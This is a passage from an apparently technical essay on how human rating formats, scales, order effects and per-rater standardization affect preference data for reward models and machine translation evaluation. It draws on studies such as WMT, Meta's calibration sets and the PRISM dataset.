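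The evaluation format also affected which model looked better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its choices between responses, then used each to select the best of 64 responses. When human evaluators chose between the selected responses and those of a reference model, the reward model trained on choices raised the win rate by 11.2 percentage points over unselected responses, compared with 5.3 for the one trained on ratings. When evaluators gave ratings instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5 points respectively, a negligible difference for a test with 553 prompts.

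It is unclear why the methods differ. According to the abstract, people rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when choosing. But in an example in the paper, some people chose a response because it was dense, and others rated it low for the same reason.

A newer dataset could help separate the effect of asking for ratings or choices from disagreement between people. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected ratings and direct choices for the same 50 open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. For each prompt, 25 people rated each of 15 responses from 1 to 5, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs, for a total of 18,750 ratings and 12,500 choices. The main article doesn't report how often the two methods agree.

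With 25 answers per pair, an analyst can distinguish indifference from divided opinion. The measure of disagreement that Jiang and colleagues use for choices does not make this distinction. It is

$$1-\frac{\max(C_1,C_2)+0.5\,C_{\text{tie}}}{C_{\text{total}}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ count the people who prefer each response. If all 25 people call the responses equal, the result is 0.5. If 12 prefer one, 12 prefer the other and one is indifferent, it is also 0.5. A developer might reasonably give both responses the same reward in the first case, but in the second case a single reward would hide a real conflict.

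### Scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had the same raters use all three scales, which avoided merging categories afterwards. Twelve graduate students and six language models scored 150 items from tests of things such as toxicity, truthfulness and summary quality. The students used the scales in random order.

The researchers used an intraclass correlation to measure agreement between the average human and average model scores. It reaches 1 only when the scores are identical and, unlike an ordinary correlation, falls when one group scores higher overall. Agreement was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

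This is weak evidence for using 0–5. With 150 items, each figure has a margin of error of about 0.05, although comparisons between scales are somewhat more precise because every scale used the same items. The 0–5 scale was best on four of the six tests, while 0–100 was best for judging whether sentences have similar meanings and 0–10 was best for judging chatbot answers. The low result for 0–10 also comes largely from the six men, whose agreement with the models fell from 0.839 on 0–5 to 0.751 on 0–10. Among the six women, it fell only from 0.831 to 0.805.

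Raters could also give fractional scores on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5. The study therefore compares numerical ranges and doesn't show how many separate categories are best. It measures agreement with language models, and higher agreement doesn't show that people expressed their own opinions more accurately.

### What a neutral option does

Adding or removing the midpoint can change a result more than adding a few categories. Mazeika and colleagues had asked language models to choose between saving lives in different countries and reported that GPT-4o valued those lives unequally. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether that result depended on forcing a choice. They asked GPT-4o to compare 11 countries in pairs, in both orders. On a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, the model always chose the midpoint, so every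 country scored 0.50. When the midpoint was removed, leaving a four-point scale, its answers ranked the countries.

Khan and colleagues argue that the question format produced the ranking. Their test shows that GPT-4o doesn't express a preference when it has a neutral option, but not that it has no bias. Training may have taught the model that equality is the acceptable answer, in which case the midpoint would hide a bias that could affect its behaviour elsewhere. Khan and colleagues also averaged answers on a scale, while Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country the model would exchange for lives in another.

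The same problem arises with human raters. Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B. Ten prefer A, and 90 are indifferent.

| Question and treatment of ties | Votes for A and B |
|---|---|
| Neutral option, ties dropped | 10–0 |
| Neutral option, each tie counted as half a vote for each side | 55–45 |
| No neutral option, indifferent people choose at random | About 55–45 |
| No neutral option, indifferent people all choose the shorter response, A | 100–0 |

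Dropping ties makes a slight preference look unanimous. Forcing a choice gives a reasonable result, a Bradley–Terry reward gap of about 0.2, if indifferent people choose at random. It fails if they all choose by the same irrelevant rule, and such a rule could also have produced GPT-4o's ranking.

How neutral answers are treated also changes how much influence different groups have. If people in one country stay near the middle more often, dropping ties removes more of their judgments. Forcing a choice keeps those judgments, but some will be arbitrary. Offering a neutral option and counting ties as half votes avoids both problems, although it can't show whether a person is indifferent, undecided or reluctant to take a side.

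Khan and colleagues also had five language models evaluate pairs of job application letters written to reflect different cultural values. When the models rated letters separately, their scores clustered more closely around neutral than when they compared two letters directly. Switching between four-, five- and six-point scales significantly changed the results for five of the six cultural dimensions. These tests used only language models, so the size of the effects may differ in people.

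### Information in distorted scores

When different people score the two responses, as probably happened in the US–German training pairs, no one person's scores can be used to rank them. Wang and Shah's random rule, introduced earlier with two reviewers and two papers, still does better than guessing.

The rule chooses the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2}$$

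where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two scores and $w$ is a function that increases with the gap but stays below 1, such as $w(d)=d/(1+d)$. To see why this beats guessing, let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the two raters' scales, and let the better item have value $u$ and the worse one $v$. The better item's lead is $d_A=f_1(u)-f_2(v)$ if the first rater scores it and $d_B=f_2(u)-f_1(v)$ if the second rater does. Adding the two gives

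$$d_A+d_B=[f_1(u)-f_1(v)]+[f_2(u)-f_2(v)]>0$$

Both brackets are positive because each rater gives higher scores to better items. So if one lead is negative, the other must be positive and larger in size. The method's confidence is therefore higher when its choice is right than when it is wrong, and random assignment makes the two cases equally likely.

No rule that always gives the same answer to the same scores can guarantee this advantage. If one rater always scores above the other, choosing the higher score selects that rater's item and is right half the time. Wang and Shah prove that comparing means or medians has the same weakness however many raters there are. For example, one rater with a very large offset can decide which mean is higher. Wang and Shah instead pair the scores of the two items, apply the random rule to each pair and take a majority vote.

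Scores can also improve a ranking when each person compares only two of many items. The method starts with an order that fits the known comparisons, then uses scores to order some neighbouring items whose order the comparisons do not settle. If every possible order is equally likely beforehand, the method recovers the full true order more often than any method that uses only rankings.

Besides random assignment, the guarantee requires each rater to always score better responses higher, although Wang and Shah extend the two-item result to noisy scores. A five-point scale breaks this condition, since a rater may give the same score to two responses of different quality. The bracketed terms in the formula above can then be zero, and the method may do no better than guessing, though it still does no worse. Wang and Shah also exclude quick crowd work, where people's scores may contradict their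 own rankings.

The random rule protects against every possible distortion, but it can be much less accurate than choosing the higher score. In a simulation where both raters used the scale identically, the random rule was right only about 62% of the time, while choosing the higher score was always right. When one rater added a full point to every score, the random rule was right about 54% of the time and choosing the higher score 50%. A developer with reason to think that raters use the scale similarly will usually do better by comparing or averaging the scores.

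## Order effects when one person rates many items

Wang and Shah's rule, like the normalizations described earlier, assumes that a rater uses the same scale from the first response to the last. But a score also depends on what the rater saw before. A rater may give a score closer to the previous one (assimilation), or may see an answer as weaker because it follows a strong one (contrast). Raters can also become stricter or more careless during a session. The first few items may set a standard for everything that follows, a form of the anchoring effect, in which an earlier number or item influences a later rating.

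### One response in a good and a poor batch

Range–frequency theory, which Parducci sets out in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, predicts how the other items in a batch affect a rating. The judgment $J$, from 0 to 1, is a weighted average:

$$J = wR + (1-w)F, \qquad R=\frac{s-s_{\min}}{s_{\max}-s_{\min}}, \qquad F=\frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

Here $R$ is the item's position between the worst and best items, and $F$ depends on the item's rank $r$ among all $N$ items, counted from the worst. *Theories of Contextual Judgement* gives these formulas for $R$ and $F$ and puts $w$ at about 0.5.

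In one of Parducci's experiments, people won small sums and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 7. One group won 1 to 21 cents, mostly the larger amounts, and the other won 7 to 27 cents, mostly the smaller ones. Both groups won 14 cents on average. With $w$ at 0.5, the theory predicted average ratings of 4.5 and 3.5, and the actual averages were 4.5 and 3.4. Parducci also lists ten comparisons involving things such as the size of squares and the sweetness of drinks. In all ten, an item near the middle of the range scored higher when most of the other items were below it, by 0.11 to 0.42 of the scale. Other researchers have doubted that rank affects satisfaction with salaries, but *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* argues that their studies were not designed to detect this effect.

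Suppose Ana rates the same chatbot response, with a quality of 6 out of 10, in two batches.

| | Good batch | Poor batch |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the five responses | 2, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 |
| Position in the range, $R$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rank, $F$ | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Judgment, $J$, with $w=0.5$ | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Score on a slider from 1 to 100 | 38 | 63 |
| Score after centring on the batch | −19 | 19 |

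The response scores 25 points higher in the poor batch than in the good one. A response of quality 8 in the good batch also scores 63, so comparing scores across the batches would produce a tie between a 6 and an 8. Centring each batch increases the error from 25 points to 37, because it also removes the real difference in quality between the batches. Ana still ranks the responses correctly within each batch.

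The theory treats the batch as a whole, but in a real session the context builds up gradually. The first response Ana rates has no rank yet, so she can only judge it against chatbots she remembers.

### Pull and contrast in crowd work

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, looked for such effects in existing data from online workers. They predicted each answer from the worker's previous answer while controlling for the item's true label or quality:

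$$x_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{t-1} + \beta_2\,\text{quality}_t + e_t$$

If order doesn't matter, $\beta_1$ is zero. A positive value means assimilation, and a negative one means contrast or the rater's belief that the same answer should not come up too often in a row.

Two of the tasks had only two possible answers. In the first, workers judged whether one sentence follows from another, in sets of 20. In the second, they judged which of two events happened first, in sets of 10. Ten workers did each set. After leaving out workers who gave the same answer throughout, Mathur and colleagues found logistic coefficients of −0.19 for the first task and −0.51 for the second. Giving an answer therefore lowered the odds of giving it again on the next item by about 17% in the first task and 40% in the second.

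The third dataset resembles ratings of chatbot answers more closely. Workers rated translations on a 100-point slider that started in the middle. At least 15 workers rated each of 12 sets of 100 translations, and the researchers z-scored each worker's ratings. The previous score pulled the next one towards it, with a coefficient of 0.030 among good workers and 0.192 among those rejected for poor work. Among good workers, the coefficient fell from 0.044 in the first third of a set to 0.015 in the last, perhaps because they had settled on how to use the slider.

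The coefficient of 0.030 probably understates the effect, because quality was measured as the average of the workers' own scores. They all saw the translations in the same order, so that average already includes some of the order effect. In a simpler comparison, translations scored 0.18 standard deviations higher when the previous translation's score was in the top third than when it was in the bottom third. A coefficient of 0.030 implies a gap of only about 0.07. Averaging the scores of 15 workers still left a gap of 0.12, because they all shared the same order.

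Mathur and colleagues do not expect this bias to change the rankings of translation systems, because each system's output appeared at random places in the sets. But the scores of individual translations are still biased, and a reward model learns from the scores of individual responses.

A fourth task, rating emotions in news headlines, showed no reliable effect among good workers. Workers gave several other ratings before rating the same emotion again, which may have weakened the earlier score's influence.

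### Fewer offensive tweets at the end of a batch

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) tested whether people's labels changed over a session. They used data that Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) had collected for *Annotation Sensitivity*, in which 908 Americans each labelled up to 50 tweets, from a set of 3,000, for hate speech and offensive language. People were about 2.8 percentage points less likely to label the fiftieth tweet as hate speech than the first, and 4.5 points less likely to label it as offensive language.

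Beck and colleagues suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but they could not test this. The tweets in a batch were in random order, but all 15 people who labelled that batch saw the same order, so the tweets near the end may have been milder by chance. The published standard errors appear to treat all 44,550 labels as independent, which makes a chance difference look less likely than it is. If the share of people who call a tweet hateful has a standard deviation of at least 25 percentage points across tweets, the standard error of the 2.8-point drop is at least 1.5 points. Chance could then explain the drop in hate speech labels, but it is less likely to explain the drop in offensive language labels.

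The order of the questions gives firmer evidence, because everyone labelled the same tweets. Some people judged a whole batch for offensive language and then again for hate speech, while others did the reverse. According to the regression results, people who judged offensive language first called about 59% of the tweets offensive, compared with about 54% for those who judged hate speech first. Doing the hate speech task first apparently made people less likely to call the tweets offensive.

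### Evidence from chatbot ratings

Few studies from 2025 and 2026 examine order effects in people's ratings of language models, and apparently no published experiment varies the order of the responses and measures the effect on slider scores. The largest relevant study, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people can also vote that both answers are bad. It included only models that had not changed.

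Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair of models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an overall average of 17.1%. In 2024, voters who chose an answer picked the stronger model's as often at the end of the period as at the start. Voters' standards for an acceptable answer rose, but their preferences between models stayed stable.

Chen and colleagues found the same rise among returning voters, whom they identified by network address. But new voters were also harsher the later they arrived, so experience with other chatbots probably raised people's standards as well. Momentary contrast does not explain the rise, because when the platform assigned someone a stronger model in one comparison, their next vote was not harsher. That test only records whether a voter rejected both answers, so it could miss a small shift on a slider.

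Repeated ratings show how much one person's scores can vary. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) searched the PRISM chatbot ratings for people who had rated an identical exchange more than once. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Across 44 cases chosen because the scores differed by at least 15 points, the average difference was 35 points.

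Ghafouri and colleagues treat the greeting as a case where the person had no real preference. Under range–frequency theory, another explanation is that the other answers affected the score. PRISM participants rated up to four answers to the same prompt, so this reply may have been the worst of four on one occasion and the best on another. Someone with stable preferences could then score it at opposite ends of the slider.

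### Why one mean per rater is not enough

Suppose Ana rates 100 responses and becomes 0.2 points stricter with each one. She then scores the last response about 20 points lower than she would have if it had come first. Centring subtracts the same mean from all her scores, so if the first and last responses are equally good and average in quality, the first ends up at about 10 and the last at about −10. Z-scoring leaves this drift in place and also shrinks the real gaps between her scores. If her scores would otherwise have a standard deviation of 10, the drift raises it to about 11.5, and dividing by the larger number makes those gaps 13% smaller.

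Turning the scores into comparisons doesn't remove the drift either. Two responses picked at random from a session of 100 are 34 positions apart on average, so drift gives the earlier one an advantage of about 7 points. In Bradley–Terry-style training, when two responses are close, the one Ana saw first would usually win. Drift between consecutive responses is only 0.2 points, though the first score may still influence the second.

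An analyst could centre Ana's scores in blocks of ten. This limits the remaining drift to about 2 points within a block, but the average quality of ten responses varies by chance by about 3 points from block to block. Centring removes that real variation too, as it did with the good and poor batches.

Adding more raters reduces the effect of drift only if the raters drift in different ways. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressing material may gradually lead raters to favour responses that offer immediate comfort. They present no measurements, but their arithmetic applies to any drift that raters share. If 20% of judgments come from raters whose chance of preferring one kind of response has risen by 15 percentage points, the overall preference shifts by 3 points, however many judgments the developer collects. They also note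 that datasets usually omit how long raters had been working and what they had seen before, so outsiders can't easily check for this drift.

### Random order, repeats and shared screens

Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, so that order effects differ between workers and tend to cancel out in averages. This takes little effort, and some studies already do it. In the comparison of grading scales described earlier, Li and colleagues shuffled the items again for each session and left about a week between sessions. But random order doesn't correct any one person's scores. Comparisons based on Ana's scores would still contain the drift, although it would no longer favour particular responses.

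Alternating good and bad items is another option if someone already knows roughly which are which. *AMEL* (2026) tested this with AI judges and detected no drift. When all the good items came before the bad ones, rejections rose steeply, though partly because the later items were worse.

Repeating some items can reveal drift directly. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) used hidden repeats to check two people who labelled examples of a writing habit as annoying or not. One gave the same label both times for 61 of 80 repeated items, and the other for 67. The second person labelled 5.6% of one group of items "annoying" in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which they labelled on a different day, but their rate stayed flat within each batch. The repeats alone did not show a reliable shift, because few labels changed in either direction. A developer would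 need many repeats per person to detect a shift this way, but raters may remember the items.

Reference items that many people judge are more practical when raters share the same drift. Chen and colleagues used votes on some model pairs to estimate how much raters' harshness changed each month, then subtracted that change from the votes on other pairs. This cut the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The method would not correct a drift specific to one rater.

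A statistical model can instead include each item's position in the session. With 100 responses in random order and a standard deviation of 10, an analyst could estimate Ana's total drift of 20 points to within about 7 points either way. A straight line would fit badly if her standard jumped overnight, as the second annotator's did, so the model should also include the day or session. The model cannot separate the effect of position from differences in quality if everyone sees the items in the same order.

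For a developer who only needs comparisons, showing the responses together is usually better than any of these corrections, because the rater judges them at nearly the same moment and against the same alternatives. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses this approach with PRISM. It compares only responses to the same prompt in the same conversation, which also keeps the rater constant. Scores within a conversation typically span 52 points, so this restriction still leaves clear differences to learn from. The slider's numbers were hidden, which also makes it less certain what each score means.

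People can be inconsistent even when they compare responses side by side. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices, and they preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers then tested their models only on pairs where the rater had called one response "much better", because judgments of "slightly better" were less consistent. This reduces noise in the test, but it also gives more influence to people who readily use the ends of the scale.

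Pairing responses only within a screen also discards information about whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to a different prompt, and whether any response on the screen is acceptable. A pollster who needs to know how much support each proposal has still has to rely on random order and repeated items.

### Order effects and culture

None of these studies establishes whether order effects differ between cultures. Beck and colleagues used only American annotators and English tweets, and Mathur and colleagues did not compare workers by country. In the Chatbot Arena data, the monthly rise in "both are bad" votes ranged from 1.52 to 3.75 points across the seven most common prompt languages. But speakers of different languages may have asked for different things and compared different models, and a prompt's language doesn't identify the voter's culture.

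Order can create an apparent cultural difference even if it affects everyone equally. If a company's raters in Kenya rate 300 responses a day, its raters in Germany rate 50, and both groups become stricter as they go, the Kenyan raters will look harsher. A comparison between countries should therefore use sessions of the same length and the same mix of responses, with a new random order for each rater.

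## Standardizing scores by rater in machine translation evaluation

A company comparing countries can try to give every rater the same mix of responses, but this is often impossible in large evaluations. Organizers of the annual competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) z-scored each rater's scores for several years, so the competition shows what happens when scores are standardized but raters see different mixes.

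### How WMT came to z-score

The method goes back to *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2013), in which online workers judged the fluency of translations on a slider from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each task contained 100 sentences, 30 of which were checks: ten exact repeats, ten human translations and ten damaged copies with two words duplicated at random. A careful worker should score a repeat about the same as the original and a damaged copy lower. Only 13.1% of workers passed a statistical test of this, although Graham and colleagues think many of the others were working in good faith.

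They then z-scored each worker's ratings. Before that, two workers who had passed the test agreed 66.8% of the time on whether a translation belonged in the upper or lower half. Afterwards they agreed 73.8% of the time, which suggests that some of their disagreement came from offset and stretch. But agreement rose even more, from 66.5% to 75.5%, when workers who had failed the test were included, so Graham and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the increase. Standardization also moved one translation system from second place to sixth out of 11, but about 80 judgments per system are too few to tell which order was right.

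*On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT* (Knowles, 2021) traces how WMT adopted the method. Raters had previously ranked five translations of the same sentence. The organizers knew this penalized systems that often appeared beside a human translation and favored those that often appeared beside weak competitors. In 2016 they tried having raters score one translation at a time from 0 to 100. The results correlated highly with the old rankings, so in 2017 they made the scores official and z-scored them by rater.

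The organizers also tried to include the same proportion of each system's output in every task of 100 translations. They reasoned that a harsh or lenient rater would then affect all systems equally. Raters also adjust their use of the scale to the general quality they see, and the organizers expected this to average out. With this balance, even raw averages are fair to all systems, and z-scoring mainly reduces noise and keeps raters who spread their scores widely from having more influence.

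### When raters see different systems

In 2019 WMT began to show raters whole documents, each translated by a single system, so that they could judge each sentence in context. Many language pairs had ten or more systems, and many documents had more than ten sentences, so a task of 100 sentences could no longer cover every system. In the English–Lithuanian evaluation, one system appeared in 51 tasks. A second system appeared in 31 of those tasks, and a third in only 23.

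Suppose Ana and Ben are equally strict, and both give each translation the score it deserves. Ana rates two translations from a strong system and two from a good one. Ben rates two from a fair system and two from a weak one. The last column shows the z-scores if each instead rates one translation from every system.

| System | Deserved score | Rater | Z-score, unequal batches | Z-score, balanced batches |
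|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 90 | Ana | 1 | 1.39 |
| Good | 70 | Ana | −1 | 0.28 |
| Fair | 60 | Ben | 1 | −0.28 |
| Weak | 40 | Ben | −1 | −1.39 |

With unequal batches, Ana's mean is 80 and Ben's is 50. This 30-point difference comes entirely from the translations, but z-scoring removes it as if Ana were lenient. The good system then ties with the weak one, and the fair system with the strong one. With balanced batches, z-scoring ranks the systems correctly, and it would still do so if Ben scored every translation 20 points lower.

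Raw scores give the right order here, but only because the raters are equally strict. If Ben added 20 points to every score, the fair system would get 80 and beat the good system's 70. As Knowles points out, it is impossible to tell from two raters' means whether one rater is more lenient or had better translations, unless both scored some of the same material.

Knowles tested how much this matters using real WMT scores from 2018 to 2020. She removed some of the scores, standardized the rest again and checked whether the remaining systems changed rank. Their raw averages would have stayed the same, so any change in rank came from z-scoring.

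| Scores removed | Order changed, separate sentences | Order changed, whole documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human translations | 4 of 21 rankings | 18 of 25 |
| Lowest-ranked system | 4 of 21 | 18 of 25 |
| Highest-ranked system | 0 of 21 | 17 of 25 |

Removing scores also leaves less data, so Knowles tried lowering the human translations' scores instead. In the 2020 English–German ranking, the system AFRL was significantly better than another system, PROMT_NMT, when she divided the human translations' scores by 1.5. When she divided them by 2, PROMT_NMT was significantly better, although neither system's raw scores had changed.

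Many of the changes only swapped systems that were already close. The test also doesn't show that raw averages would have been more accurate, since they keep every difference in leniency between raters. When systems are judged on different documents, raw averages also reflect how hard those documents were. Knowles found that some documents were easy for nearly every system and others were hard.

### When z-scoring does little harm

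If every rater scores the same mix of systems and documents, each rater's mean reflects the same average quality, and subtracting that quality lowers every system's score equally. Random assignment achieves this on average, but any one rater's batch can be unusually good or bad. If translation quality has a standard deviation of 20 points, the average quality of a random batch has a standard deviation across raters of about 2 points with 100 translations and about 6 with ten. These errors favour no particular system, so their effect on system averages shrinks as more raters take part.

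WMT chose documents at random in 2019, but all the sentences in a document come from the same system and the same text, so 100 sentences from ten documents are closer to ten independent ratings than to 100. In some of the data, the organizers also standardized each task separately, even if one person had done several. Combining a person's tasks would give a steadier mean, but Knowles notes that this would not be enough unless raters also saw comparable mixes overall.

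The spread of quality has to be similar across batches too. If a rater's batch includes one terrible system, their scores will have a large standard deviation, and dividing by it shrinks the differences between the other systems in that batch.

### Meta's shared calibration set

Raters of different languages can't share a balanced batch, because someone who judges translations from Amharic usually can't judge translations from Zulu. Meta still wanted to compare languages, to decide whether its translations for each were good enough to use. Z-scoring by rater would have set every language's average score to zero.

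*Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* (Licht, Gao and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's solution. Professional translators rated translations on a five-point scale called XSTS, which measures how closely two texts match in meaning. All of them knew English, so they also rated the same 1,000 pairs of English sentences, each made up of a machine translation into English and a human translation of the same text. The pairs covered a wide range of quality, and Licht and colleagues chose ones on which earlier raters had agreed.

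If $C$ is the average consensus score for the shared pairs and $m_g$ is the average that raters of language $g$ gave them, the adjusted score is

$$x_{\text{adjusted}} = x + (C - m_g)$$

If the consensus is 3.0 and the raters of one language average 3.2, they are probably lenient, so 0.2 is subtracted from all their scores. The shared pairs serve the same purpose as anchoring vignettes. They would also solve the problem with Ana and Ben. If the two are equally strict, they would have the same average on the shared items, so the 30-point difference between their batches would remain.

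Licht and colleagues tried this on 14 languages. The table shows five of them, for translation into English.

| Language | Raw score (rank) | Adjusted score (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.94 (1) | 4.64 (3) |
| Slovenian | 4.88 (2) | 4.47 (5) |
| Portuguese | 4.61 (5) | 4.65 (2) |
| Bulgarian | 3.70 (10) | 4.19 (7) |
| Georgian | 1.04 (14) | 1.02 (14) |

No true scores exist to check these against. Licht and colleagues find the new order more plausible, partly because Portuguese is closer to English than Hindi is and had over six times as much training data. The adjustment also raised the correlation with BLEU, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, from 0.797 to 0.854 across both directions of translation. BLEU doesn't depend on how lenient the raters are, so a successful correction should raise the correlation. But BLEU has well-known faults, and with only 14 languages,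 some of the increase could be due to chance.

A constant shift also works badly near the ends of a scale. Subtracting 0.30 from every Hindi score limits even a perfect Hindi translation to 4.70, while a perfect Bulgarian one would get 5.49 on a scale that ends at 5. Licht and colleagues also tried rescaling the scores as well as shifting them, by assuming that human translations were equally good in every language. This raised the correlation with BLEU to 0.839, slightly less than the shift alone did, and gave Georgian a score of 0.90, below the scale's minimum of 1.

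As with vignettes, the adjustment works only if raters apply the same standard to the shared pairs as to their real work. Licht and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, since raters compare two English sentences in the shared pairs but texts in two languages in their real work. A translator might be strict about their native language and forgiving about English, and the adjustment would then make the scores for their native language too low. Knowles suggests calibration tasks for WMT too, but warns that raters may use the scale differently when the rest of their work contains a different mix of translations.

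Meta went on to use shared calibration sets in *No Language Left Behind* (2022), its project to translate about 200 languages.

### WMT in 2025 and 2026

By 2025 the organizers were basing the official ranking of systems on plain averages, without standardizing the scores. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, explain that for most language pairs, annotators marked the errors in each translation and then gave it a score from 0 to 100. All annotators for a language pair also completed the same control task, so that the organizers could study each person's bias and reliability.

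The control tasks also show what standardization can't fix. The average correlation between two annotators' scores was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, which had three annotators, but only 0.23 for Chinese, which had 39. Shifting or rescaling a rater's scores doesn't affect correlations, so z-scoring or a calibration shift would leave the Chinese figure at 0.23. In Serbian, some translations seem to have lost points only because they used the Latin alphabet instead of Cyrillic, and their scores ranged from 10 to 90. If a rater objects to one alphabet, only their scores for translations in that alphabet need correcting, and subtracting a single mean per rater can't do that.

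Kocmi and colleagues warn against comparing scores directly between languages. Human translations averaged 92.6 in Bhojpuri, spoken in India and Nepal, and 9.6 in Maasai, spoken in Kenya and Tanzania. Each language pair had its own control task, so we can't tell from these tasks how much of the gap comes from stricter raters. A shared set like Meta's could help, although the Maasai raters might judge English by a different standard than they use for Maasai.

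For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to have people compare several translations side by side and to choose dynamically which translations they rate, so that people could evaluate nearly every system. The conference programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the results as "Contrastive Dynamic Human Evaluation at Scale". *In the Blind* (2026) counts 102,060 annotation items for 48 systems in the published data.

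*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested the side-by-side format with professional translators on ten sets of Japanese translations. Written descriptions explained the scores; for example, 45–60% meant that a translation conveyed the main ideas but needed substantial revision. Raters took 53.7 seconds per passage when they saw three translations at once, compared with 77.8 seconds when they saw one. The average difference between two raters' scores for the same translation also fell, from 20.0 points to 17.0.

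Zouhar and colleagues rank systems by plain averages, which they consider easier to interpret than a statistical correction, although they found that a translation scored slightly lower when shown beside a stronger one. The number of translations on the screen mattered more. All ten sets scored at least 5 points higher when raters saw two translations together than when they saw one, so it would be unfair to compare averages from screens showing different numbers of translations.

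Plain averages also require raters to be balanced across systems, because a system that happens to get more lenient raters will score higher. But unlike z-scores, they don't lower a translation's score because its rater also judged better ones. If dynamic sampling gives raters different mixes of systems, z-scoring would bring back the problem Knowles found.

### Consultations where each country rates different conversations

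The same problem can arise when a company asks people in several countries to talk to chatbots and rate the answers. Suppose everyone in Germany and Kenya gives one chatbot's answers 80 and another's 60, and the answers deserve those scores. Each person rates ten answers, of which eight come from the better chatbot in Germany but only two in Kenya.

| | Germany | Kenya |
|---|---|---|
| Average raw score | 76 | 64 |
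| Z-score, better chatbot | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Z-score, weaker chatbot | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The raw averages make Germans look more satisfied with AI in general, while the z-scores make Kenyans look more enthusiastic about both chatbots. Neither difference reflects people's opinions. Only the gap between the two chatbots can be compared across countries, and it is 2.5 in both. A company that wants to know which chatbot people prefer should therefore have each person rate answers from both, preferably to the same question.

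Sometimes the company needs to know about the difference in quality. If a chatbot writes worse Swahili than German, low ratings from Swahili speakers are evidence that it serves them badly. Z-scoring each person's ratings would remove that evidence.

Shared conversations could help distinguish poor answers from strict raters, but they would be harder to use in a consultation than they were for Meta. Participants may have no language in common, and translation can make a conversation better or worse. Each person can also rate far fewer than 1,000 items. If a person's scores typically differ from the consensus by 20 points in either direction, ten shared conversations would leave that person's correction uncertain by about 6 points.

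Averaging over hundreds of people in a country reduces this error, but if most of them find blunt answers rude, for example, the correction will still treat that shared opinion as strictness. Translation has a similar problem. Knowles and Lo (2024) note in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation* that an ideal translation in one dialect may be wrong in another.

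## PRISM: calibrating raters from 75 countries for a reward model

PRISM, a public dataset of chatbot ratings, comes from a consultation of this kind. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Project*, recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Nearly all of them then chatted with some of 21 language models about topics they chose and scored a total of 68,371 responses.

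### A slider without numbers

Participants wrote an opening prompt and rated each response from up to four models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the model they had rated highest, which gave two responses at each turn. The interface recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number from participants, so that earlier numbers would not influence later ratings.

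Kirk and colleagues give three reasons for this scale: it encourages people to express a subjective view, researchers can turn scores into rankings but cannot recover scores from rankings, and scores show how strongly someone prefers one response, which a choice between two does not. They accept that a slider takes more thought, adds noise to each person's scores and makes people harder to compare than rankings do. In hindsight, they think it might have been smarter to make participants rank the responses, or to collect both scores and rankings.

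The scores bunch at 1, 50 and 100. The slider started at 50, so a score of 50 can mean either a considered middle rating or an untouched slider.

People's average scores also differ widely. Raj, who used PRISM to test the PEBS method, estimates that, after removing chance variation, raters' offsets have a variance of 115.7, or a standard deviation of about 10.8 points. If the offsets follow a bell curve, about a third of raters rate more than 11 points above or below the average.

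Some of this spread may reflect differences in satisfaction. Kirk and colleagues imagine one person who scores two responses 75 and 70, and another who scores them 20 and 5. The second person may be a harsh rater, or may belong to a community that all the models serve badly. Kirk and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. In *PEARL*, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy (2026) note that one PRISM user can score a response 85 and another 40, and treat this as a sign of personal preferences. The gap could equally come from two people with the same opinion and different offsets.

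Responses that several people rated would help calibrate raters, but PRISM has few. Three people happened to ask "Does God exist?" and receive the answer "yes", which they scored 71, 17 and 17. Eight people scored the same reply to "hello" between 21 and 100. Kirk and colleagues plan to give several participants the same conversations, which would provide something like Meta's shared calibration set.

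### Averaging raw scores

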